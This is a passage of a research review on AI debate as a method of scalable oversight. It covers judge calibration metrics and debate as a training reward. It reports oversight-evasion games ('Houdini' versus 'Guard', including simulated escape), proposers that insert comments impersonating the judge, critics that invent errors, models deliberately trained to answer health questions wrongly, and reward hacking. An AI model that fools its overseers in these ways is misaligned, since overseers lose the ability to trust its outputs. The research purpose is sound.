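Here *q* is the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth, from the formula given earlier. In the earlier example, the judge believes the AI with probability 0.8 when it is truthful and 0.6 when it lies, so *q* is 0.57. The AI's expected score is then 0.57 × (−0.22) + 0.43 × (−0.51), or about −0.35. Scores closer to zero are better for the AI.

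A positive slope means that more successful AIs also have more to gain from honesty. With five AIs arguing about school mathematics, the slopes were:

| Protocol | Change in agent score difference per unit of expected agent score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 0.67 to 1.96 |
| Consultancy, four versions | −7.16 to 6.82 |
| A single argument, with no questions from the judge | 12.06 |

The consultancy slopes vary so much that they show no clear trend. Consultants' expected scores were all high, so the points are close together on the horizontal axis, and small differences can tilt the line steeply either way. A steep slope alone is a poor reason to choose a protocol, because the single argument had the steepest slope but a lower agent score difference than debate, about the same as for a judge with no help.

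The slopes for debate have a different problem. When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, *p*<sub>false</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>, so both axes depend on a single number. With β set to 1, as in this experiment, *q* equals *p*<sub>true</sub>, and the formula becomes:

expected agent score in simultaneous self-play = *p*<sub>true</sub> × log *p*<sub>true</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>) × log (1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>)

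This is −0.69 when the judge is undecided and −0.50 when the judge gives the true answer a probability of either 80% or 20%. On any one question, the score therefore measures how decided the judge is, not how well the model argues. The Brier scores used in the experiment have the same symmetry. Because the judge usually favoured the truth, a more decided judge would also tend to produce a larger agent score difference, so the slope could be positive even if no debater was more persuasive than another.

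### When one side pulls ahead

In self-play, both debaters improve together. The result can be very different if only one of them does. Here is an imaginary model before and after an upgrade:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when defending the truth | 200 | 500 |
| Rating when defending a falsehood | 0 | 250 |
| Judge accuracy in self-play | 76% | 81% |

The slope is positive because the model gained more on the true side than on the false side. But if the upgraded model defends a falsehood against the old model, its rating is 250 and the old model's rating on the honest side is 200, so the falsehood wins 57% of the time. Rising accuracy in self-play therefore doesn't show that the judge will be accurate when the AI under supervision faces a weaker opponent.

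Radhakrishnan tested unequal debaters by plotting judge accuracy against the difference between the honest and dishonest debaters' ratings. The update reports that these differences affected accuracy "quite seriously". Training the judge reduced this effect but left much room for improvement.

The debaters can also become more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four games between a "Houdini", which tries to escape oversight, and a "Guard", which tries to prevent it. In debate, the debaters are the Houdini and the judge is the Guard, so oversight succeeds when the judge picks the right answer. The other games were a contest to hide and detect malicious code, a simulated escape from an AI company, and the party game Mafia.

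The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They compared both with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, a measure of general ability based on people's votes on chatbots' answers. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better at judging but no better at misleading the judge. Results were similar on two of the three other sets of questions.

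Engels and colleagues consider this promising, and it is better than stronger debaters fooling the judge more often. But it also means that stronger debaters did not make the judge more accurate, because their Houdini ratings would then have fallen. The result is closer to Radhakrishnan's flat line than to the rising line that Khan and colleagues found.

The next step was to estimate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed:

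chance of success = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

Two steps with an 80% chance each give 64%, which is better than a single large step with a 60% chance. Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable than the first Guard:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
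| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The rate is far higher than in the other three games, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the highest of the four, but random players almost never win the others. As the gap widens further, the chances of success generally fall, and in debate they approach 50%. This is compatible with the flat results for debaters, because a wider gap can also mean a weaker judge.

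These figures are also extrapolations, because no judge in the experiment faced debaters 400 points ahead of it. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274 points.

General ability may be the wrong way to measure the gap between debater and judge. In the experiments with critics described earlier, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems by itself and its judge solved 65.2%. Debate clearly helped that judge. Qwen3.5-35B was further ahead of its judge, at 65.2% against 52.0%, but debate made no detectable difference. Carro and colleagues considered both the members of the public and the small open models far behind their debaters, yet debate helped the people and harmed one of the models, Gemma-3-4B.

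### From a slope to a forecast

Using a slope to predict how debate will work with future AI assumes that whatever caused the trend will continue, but the existing experiments make that cause hard to identify. In the tournament of 20 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo was more persuasive than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it was also a more capable model that quoted more reliably, and either difference could have helped the judge.

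Comparing versions of the same model avoids most of this problem, but the results are less consistent. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose when they improved a debater by sampling more drafts, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant rise. Training the debaters raised accuracy by 4 points in one study and had no strong effect in the other.

Honesty training is a more serious problem. Khan and colleagues think that their consultants improved most at defending wrong answers because they already defended right ones well, and optimisation let them explore deception. A future debater might be willing to deceive from the start. If the upgraded model in the earlier example gained another 200 points when defending falsehoods and none when defending the truth, judge accuracy in self-play would fall from 81% to 57%. No one could have predicted this fall from the earlier upward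 trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful, which might be less reluctant to argue for a falsehood.

These slopes also cover a narrow range of debaters, with no model newer than early 2025, and extending a straight line cannot predict the effect of a strategy that only more capable models can use. Arnesen and colleagues mention that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. Longer training can also teach models to exploit the judge, and in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdicts got worse as training went on.

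A further objection is that the same judge often determines both the debaters' ratings and the accuracy plotted against them. A debater could earn a high rating by appealing to a preference of the judge, such as a liking for long quotations, that happens to favour the truth on these questions. The trend might then disappear with other questions or another judge.

There are good replies to part of this objection. Khan and colleagues calculated the ratings on 291 questions and measured accuracy on a separate set of 400, so the trend can't come from quirks of individual questions. The trend also appeared with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had selected the debaters' drafts. Arnesen and colleagues had their debates judged by GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters' win rates under GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge, compared with 0.51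 for consultants.

These checks make it unlikely that the debaters had merely learned to appeal to one model. They don't rule out weaknesses that language models share, and all of these questions concerned hidden stories. There is also little evidence that human judges become more accurate as debaters grow stronger. For them, a gap of 139 rating points between two debaters made very little difference.

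## Whether the judge's confidence can be trusted

Accuracy gives the same weight to a confident verdict as to one that was close to a guess. People who act on verdicts would treat the two differently, because they can double-check a doubtful verdict but will probably rely on a confident one. Many experimenters therefore ask the judge for a confidence level as well as an answer.

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts that a calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. To draw a calibration plot, the experimenter groups verdicts by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. The judge is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The expected calibration error is the average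 vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence and the outcome. Confidence is the probability the judge gives to the chosen answer, and the outcome is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right verdict scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

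If *c* is the confidence of a group of verdicts and *a* is the share of them that are right, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = 0.25 + average of (*c* − *a*)<sup>2</sup> − average of (*a* − 0.5)<sup>2</sup>

The average of (*c* − *a*)<sup>2</sup> measures miscalibration. The average of (*a* − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> measures discrimination, which is how well the judge separates true answers from false ones. Discrimination is zero if half the verdicts are correct at every level of confidence, and 0.25 if every verdict is correct.

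When either answer to a question is equally likely to be true, a judge that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. But the judge is useless, because its confidence does not discriminate between true and false answers.

Accuracy can also conceal a difference in confidence. Here are two imaginary judges who each give 100 verdicts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
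|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% confidence | 54 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Right at 65% confidence | 26 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong at 90% confidence | 6 | 15 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.034 |
| Discrimination | 0.105 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.190 |

Judge B makes two and a half times as many confident mistakes. Persuasive falsehood would produce this pattern, because a debater defending a false answer tries to make the judge sure of it. A confused judge will also make mistakes, but mostly at a confidence near 50%. Michael and colleagues hoped that when arguments became too complex to follow, debate would leave the judge uncertain instead of confidently wrong. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described the aim as a judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes. Ambiguous questions and careless reading can also cause confident errors, so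 such errors do not prove that a debater deceived the judge.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If mistakes are expensive, users can set a confidence threshold and ignore every verdict below it. Two numbers describe the result:

selective accuracy = right verdicts at or above the threshold / all verdicts at or above the threshold

coverage = verdicts at or above the threshold / all verdicts

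At a 75% threshold, both imaginary judges have 60% coverage. Judge A's selective accuracy is 90%, but Judge B's is only 75%, which is lower than its accuracy across all verdicts.

The human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were more like Judge A. Dropping debate verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. Wrong verdicts fell from 12% of all questions to about 4%. Debate also had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every threshold.

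These figures imply that the discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time, though the judges were less than 75% confident in them. This fits the finding that people judging debates were underconfident. The rating scale may have contributed. It stopped at 95%, so a judge who was certain and always right would have looked slightly underconfident.

Khan and colleagues also report lower Brier scores for debate than for consultancy and interpret this as better calibration. But higher accuracy lowers the score even when calibration doesn't improve. Their human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. If the judges had always stated those percentages as their confidence, they would have been perfectly calibrated in both settings, but their Brier scores would have been 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106 in debate and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 in consultancy.

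Confidence can also help combine several people's verdicts. Khan and colleagues had several judges for each question, added up the confidence given to each answer, and picked the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Simple majority votes helped too, but weighting by confidence worked best.

### Overconfidence near certainty

Michael and colleagues had found a less reassuring pattern a few months earlier. Their main debaters were people, including members of New York University's debate team, although they also tested GPT-4. The judges gave probabilities after every round and decided when to stop. They competed on a leaderboard for the highest average score:

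judge's score = log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

This formula rewards honest reporting. Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Before the penalty for continuing, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, while exaggerating to 90% gives −1.10, because a confident mistake lowers the score so much.

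| | Judge accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than three of the four average scores. The penalty for continuing explains only part of this, because human consultancies lasted four rounds on average. The penalty was therefore at most about 0.2, and their average score without it would still be no better than −1.04. A judge with the same 74% accuracy who always reported 74% confidence in their answer would have scored −0.83.

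The judges were overconfident in all four settings when they gave a probability above 90%. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

An overconfident judge can also end a debate too early. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind the final verdict.

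The GPT-4 results illustrate the problem with the judge who always says 50%. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities from every round, debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest calibration error of all. They attribute this to the many probabilities between 50% and 60%, where judges were comparatively well calibrated. The judges had often learned too little to be confident, so the low error doesn't show that the debates were good.

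It is unclear why the judges in the later experiment were underconfident instead. They worked with different debaters and could not report confidence above 95%, where overconfidence was worst in the earlier study. They also received no feedback after their initial training, whereas the earlier judges saw the correct answer after every session. Feedback should have improved the earlier judges' calibration, so it doesn't explain the difference.

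### When judges already hold a view

In the COVID-19 experiment from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones, for example that the virus was man-made and vaccines were ineffective. They judged claims such as that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

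Judges gave each verdict a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The last column of this table gives the Brier score of an imaginary judge with the same accuracy who always states that accuracy as their confidence:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
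| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate improved the judges' Brier score by 0.041. Higher accuracy accounts for about 0.023 of this, and the rest comes from more appropriate confidence. Consultancy worsened the score by 0.069, almost entirely because the judges' confidence became less appropriate, since accuracy barely changed. Even after debate, the judges scored worse than if they had given the same rating every time. They were still overconfident, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

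Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, consultancy raised confidence in the wrong answer by 20.0% and debate raised it by 9.9%. High initial confidence only partly prevented judges from abandoning right answers. Those who started with the right answer and a confidence rating of at least 70 abandoned it in 26.7% of consultancies and 13.1% of debates.

The comparison is less certain because the debates had more experienced and more carefully selected judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' Brier scores before the debates were no better than those before the consultancies, which is somewhat reassuring, but thoughtful people may still make better use of a debate.

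The rating scale is also hard to read as a probability. Someone choosing between true and false should be at least 50% confident in the answer they choose, yet judges could enter any number down to 0. A rating of 30 probably meant "not very sure" rather than "I am probably wrong". Treating it as a 30% chance of being right makes the judge look badly calibrated.

Carro and colleagues used a similar scale in their experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". They reported selective accuracy, which requires only that higher ratings mean more confidence. For people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% over all verdicts, 74.0% for ratings of at least 75, and 75.0% for ratings of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the highest threshold, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Verdicts below that threshold were right about 56%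 of the time, so the ratings were informative.

Judges with low confidence before the debate improved by about 4 percentage points more than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts. Majority voting was 62.5% accurate after the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. But the weighted vote was already 2.8 points ahead before the debate, so it gained no more from the debate than the majority vote did.

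### Using the judge's probability as a reward

A model judge's confidence can be measured without asking for it, because a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the labels "A" and "B". The model was consistently overconfident on the same transcripts that people had judged. Changing the order of the answers sometimes reversed its verdict, and in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident despite the reversal.

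This matters more when the judge's probability becomes a training reward. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater on pairs of speeches defending the same answer, and used the judge's confidence to set how strongly the debater should prefer one speech to the other:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−7(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer after each speech. Suppose neither speech contains much evidence. A calibrated judge might end up at 52% after one and 50% after the other, which gives a target preference of 53.5%, so the debater learns almost nothing. An overconfident judge might go to 90% after one and 10% after the other for some trivial reason. The target is then 99.6%, and the debater learns to imitate an irrelevant feature of the winning speech. Overconfidence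 also strengthens the right lessons, but training can no longer distinguish strong evidence from trivial reasons.

A judge can also be too trusting. In the earlier experiment, the strongest consultants persuaded the model judge about 90% of the time, so a consultant could earn nearly the full reward whether or not it was right. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a judge that took into account that a consultant in these experiments is wrong half the time.

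The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier studies with human judges. It learned to predict each human judge's verdict and confidence, including in the roughly 10% of cases where the verdict was wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote down probabilities that clustered near the extremes. After fine-tuning, the best calibrated numbers came from the probabilities the model assigned to each debater's name. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated.

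This calibration did not carry over completely to new consultants. Before the researchers trained their own consultant to persuade, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, although the consultant was right in half of its sessions. They suspect the judge was sceptical because it had been trained on consultancies with people and GPT-4-Turbo, whereas the new consultant was a much smaller model. A judge's calibration therefore has to be measured again whenever the debaters change, as they do constantly during training.

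Arnesen and colleagues also found a way to correct a judge that is too trusting or too sceptical overall. They ran a separate consultancy for each answer to a question and combined the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a consultant's answer 80% when it is true and 60% when it is false. In separate sessions the judge accepts both answers and is right only once, but the true answer has the higher probability. Combining the probabilities raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, which closed almost half of the 9-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, even though the judge never saw both cases together.

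### Calibration as a test of a protocol feature

If a protocol feature such as verified quotations improves calibration when the judges, questions and debaters stay the same, users can take the judge's stated confidence more literally. But the judges may not be better at finding the truth, because a feature that confused them could also improve calibration by moving their probabilities towards 50%. Discrimination would fall in that case, so reporting it separately would reveal the problem.

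Experimenters can also fix some miscalibration without changing the debate. If Judge B's verdicts at 90% confidence are reliably right 75% of the time, users can read "90%" as "75%". Doing the same for the other group would reduce Judge B's Brier score from 0.190 to 0.156. This kind of correction cannot improve discrimination, so a feature that does is more valuable. It also requires a set of debates with known answers and may fail with new debaters.

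Selective accuracy needs a similar check. Suppose 65% of verdicts pass the confidence threshold without a feature, and 94% of those are correct, while 40% pass with the feature, and 95% of those are correct. The feature may only have made judges less confident, so that fewer verdicts passed. Comparing the most confident 40% of verdicts in both conditions removes this effect.

Calibration also depends on how often the AI is right. A judge might be calibrated in random consultancy, where the consultant is right half the time, and give the consultant's answer a 70% chance of being true. If the consultant were right 88% of the time and its errors were no easier to spot, the same arguments would justify about 94% confidence. A judge who still said 70% would be badly underconfident, despite being just as good at telling true answers from false ones.

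## Metrics when debate is used for training

Accuracy, persuasiveness ratings and calibration describe how a judge responds to a particular set of debaters. When the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, the debaters keep changing to win more of them. If the judge has a weakness, such as trusting confident language, the debaters are likely to learn to exploit it. A protocol that produces accurate verdicts before training may therefore produce poor ones afterwards.

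Training also changes what the experimenter wants to know. When deploying a model trained by debate, Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critique, any later turns and the verdict. Users would never see a debate, so what matters to them is whether the answers are right.

Earlier training experiments could not measure whether debaters learned to give correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so half of the answers were wrong regardless of what the debaters learned, and only the judge's verdicts could improve. In newer experiments, the proposer writes its own answer and the experimenter grades it for correctness.

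### Proposer accuracy, reward and judge hacking

The main measure ignores the judge's opinion:

proposer accuracy = correct answers from the proposer / all answers from the proposer

The reward, by contrast, comes from the judge. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

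The clearest sign that a proposer is hacking the judge is that reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. Kenton and colleagues rely on a related sign, a fall in the judge's Matthews coefficient during training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced a stark case of judge hacking without any debate. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The difference between the two numbers has a simple formula:

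judge–truth gap = share of answers accepted − proposer accuracy

judge–truth gap = (1 − proposer accuracy) × false acceptance rate − proposer accuracy × false rejection rate

Before training, the model was right 21% of the time, and as judge it accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of right ones. The gap between the share of answers it accepted and the share that were right was 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or 0.51. After training, the gap was 0.74.

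The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it stays small when the proposer is usually right, even if the judge is easy to hack. When Zhou allowed step-by-step reasoning and the model started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09. An experimenter who tests a protocol on easy problems could mistake a small gap for evidence that the protocol is safe.

A gap of zero does not prove that the judge is reliable either. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who rejects 20% of those and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes 12 errors of each kind per 100 answers. The gap is zero, but 24% of the verdicts are wrong. The gap turns negative when a critic persuades the judge to reject too many right answers.

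Judge quality can also fall without any hacking. As a proposer improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Zhou checked for other causes by repeating the training with rewards for correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap then changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. With rewards for accepted answers, acceptance had risen by 14 points and accuracy had not improved, so rewarding acceptance caused the inflation.

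The length of training matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy first improved under rewards from an AI evaluator, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. A shorter experiment would have shown only the improvement. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the drop.

An unrealistic experiment can also create the appearance of hacking. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes an attempt to reproduce part of a well-known study in which reward rose but accuracy did not. In a more realistic version, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70%.

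### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class (the policy) on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. This was slightly more than the policy could solve at the start of training, but the policy soon overtook the judge.

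In the debate version, the policy played both proposer and critic. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded correct answers directly, to show what training could achieve with perfect verdicts. The results below come from problems the policy had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's Matthews coefficient |
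|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Roughly level | Not applicable |

Debate raised the peak by only 2.1 points, but this understates its advantage. Finding a peak requires ground truth, which people who need an AI judge usually lack. They would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that passes it and declines.

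After the same number of steps, the proposer had trained less in debate than in the baseline, because debate used a learning rate four times lower, for stability, and spent about half of each batch on the critic. This could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, though it does not obviously explain the higher peak. A baseline trained equally slowly would help separate the effect of training speed from that of the critic.

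Kenton and colleagues also read samples of the transcripts, partly with automated help. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the proposer did not learn to insert such comments, but it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

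Testing on new problems does not expose judge hacking if the experimenter looks only at the reward, because the usual sign of over-fitting, a reward that fails to carry over, is missing. Models trained against the judge had a smaller difference in reward between old and new problems than the model trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge may work on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

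Other attempts to train debaters have failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. Their one-billion-parameter models learned to exploit the estimator or stopped producing informative arguments. Results from such small models are weak evidence about more capable ones, but the study also shows that a perfect Brier score can be misleading. In runs without training, some debates received a perfect score of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, leaving nothing to score.

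### Better answers and worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy and judge quality moved in opposite directions in the parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word.

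The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training and ended above that of a proposer trained without a critic. But after about 50 steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then called the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

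The rise in accuracy comes from a single run per protocol, which makes it less impressive. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and they think Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning for this reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit.

Still, there is no contradiction in answers improving while verdicts get worse. Many training algorithms compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce the ones with the highest rewards. They need right answers to earn more than wrong ones, but it does not matter whether the judge accepts many answers or few. Here is an imaginary judge early and late in training, with 70% of answers right in both cases:

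| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 10% |
| Judge accuracy | 72% | 48% |
| Average extra reward for a right answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The late judge is wrong more than half the time, but a right answer still earns 0.20 more on average than a wrong one, so the proposer has the same reason to improve.

A judge can also be accurate but useless for training algorithms that compare answers to the same problem. Suppose a proposer is right on 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and the judge accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the judge's accuracy is 80% and its Matthews coefficient is 0.61. But all answers to the same problem earn the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. Experimenters should therefore also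 report the difference in reward between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

### Is such a protocol working?

Researchers disagree about how much bad verdicts matter if the answers keep improving. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the truth. The critic may lie, because its only purpose is to challenge the proposer's first answer. On this view, an overly harsh judge is tolerable and might even be useful, since the proposer has to write solutions that survive unfair attacks.

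In one test that supports this, they weakened the judge and instructed both the proposer and the critic to mislead it. The critic invented arithmetic errors, training did not correct this, and the verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate with the same judge. But the proposer learned to ignore its instructions, and its peak accuracy was about the same as without them.

If the critic comes to win every time, right and wrong answers both earn the proposer a reward of zero, leaving it nothing to learn from. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of the critic's output, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic hack the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapse. Falling judge quality can be an early warning of such a collapse, even while accuracy is still rising.

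Dismissing the critic's behaviour as a by-product is also a problem, because the proposer and critic in this experiment were the same model with different instructions. The model that users would receive has therefore also been rewarded for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues themselves worry that rewarding an AI for getting around its users' intentions could teach it more generally that the ends justify the means, and the same concern applies to rewarding a critic for false accusations. Using separate models would reduce the risk but require twice as much memory.

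The strongest reason to care about the judge's verdicts is that debate is meant for tasks without ground truth. If experimenters can mark the answers, they can train on the marks and don't need a debate. Rising proposer accuracy on mathematics is good evidence that training worked on mathematics. We can expect the same on research proposals only if we have reason to think the judge will still favour better answers, which is harder to believe if emotive language can sway the judge.

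Carro and colleagues raise a similar concern about fully automated training, because most of the weaker AI judges in their experiments gained little from debate. However, they measured verdicts before any training, and a judge can provide useful rewards even if debate doesn't make it more accurate.

For tasks whose answers nobody can check, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger AI judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. But Zhou's results show that a stronger judge can share the weaknesses that the proposer has learned to exploit. After the small model had learned to fool itself, a related model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of its wrong answers, up from 57% before training. Even a panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%.

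### When average accuracy hides a failure

Proposer accuracy can also mislead if it covers many subjects. To test this, Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They then trained it through debate, which should have restored its accuracy, but instructed it to keep answering health questions wrongly. Roughly 14% of the training questions were about health.

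Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed it further. In a similar case, a model with 80% accuracy on other subjects and 40% on health would average 74%, and its weakness on health would be hard to detect from that average alone.

The judge's verdicts would not have revealed it either. The debaters were bad at hiding their deliberate mistakes, and judges usually penalised them. Brown and colleagues conclude that what the model learned from other questions did not transfer to health questions while the instruction was in place. When half of the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. Without the instruction, the proportion of health questions made no difference.

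### Imitating training with best-of-N

Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method to study proposer accuracy. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each solution with one of its critiques and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The experimenters can use the resulting tree of 2,500 scored debates per problem to calculate what would happen if either side chose its arguments more carefully.

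A critic with a budget of *m* draws *m* critiques of a solution at random and keeps the one that leaves the judge least convinced. The solution's value is the average score after this choice. A proposer with a budget of *n* then draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. Proposer accuracy is the chance that this solution is correct. Larger budgets for the critic and proposer simulate more training.

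A tree with two solutions and two critiques of each is enough to show how this works. The numbers are the judge's probabilities that the solution is right:

| | No critique | After a weak critique | After a strong critique | Average over critiques | Critic keeps the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Right solution | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

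A proposer that picks at random is right 50% of the time. If it draws two solutions, with repeats allowed, and keeps the higher-scoring one, it selects the top-scoring solution 75% of the time. Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher, so the proposer's win rate rises from 80% to 85% while its accuracy falls to 25%. With a randomly chosen critique, the right solution scores higher and accuracy rises to 75%. A more careful critic widens the difference between the scores but does not change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

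Arcadia Alignment plots accuracy against win rate as the proposer's budget grows from 1 to 20. If the line rises to the right, the proposer is winning more because its answers are better. If the line turns downwards, the proposer is winning more with worse answers, which is overfitting to the judge.

This over-fitting appeared on programming problems when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed it, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. A critic also reduced judge hacking on formal mathematical proofs. Visual puzzles showed no such over-fitting, since choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

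Giving the critic a larger budget had no detectable effect on average. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging critique added little in most cases. The benefit seems to come mainly from a more reliable score rather than from harsher criticism.

This null result covers only 28 problems, and choosing from a fixed set of critiques makes the estimates noisier as the critic's budget grows. On five of ten programming problems, a more selective critic did help, because the better critiques included an input that made the program fail.

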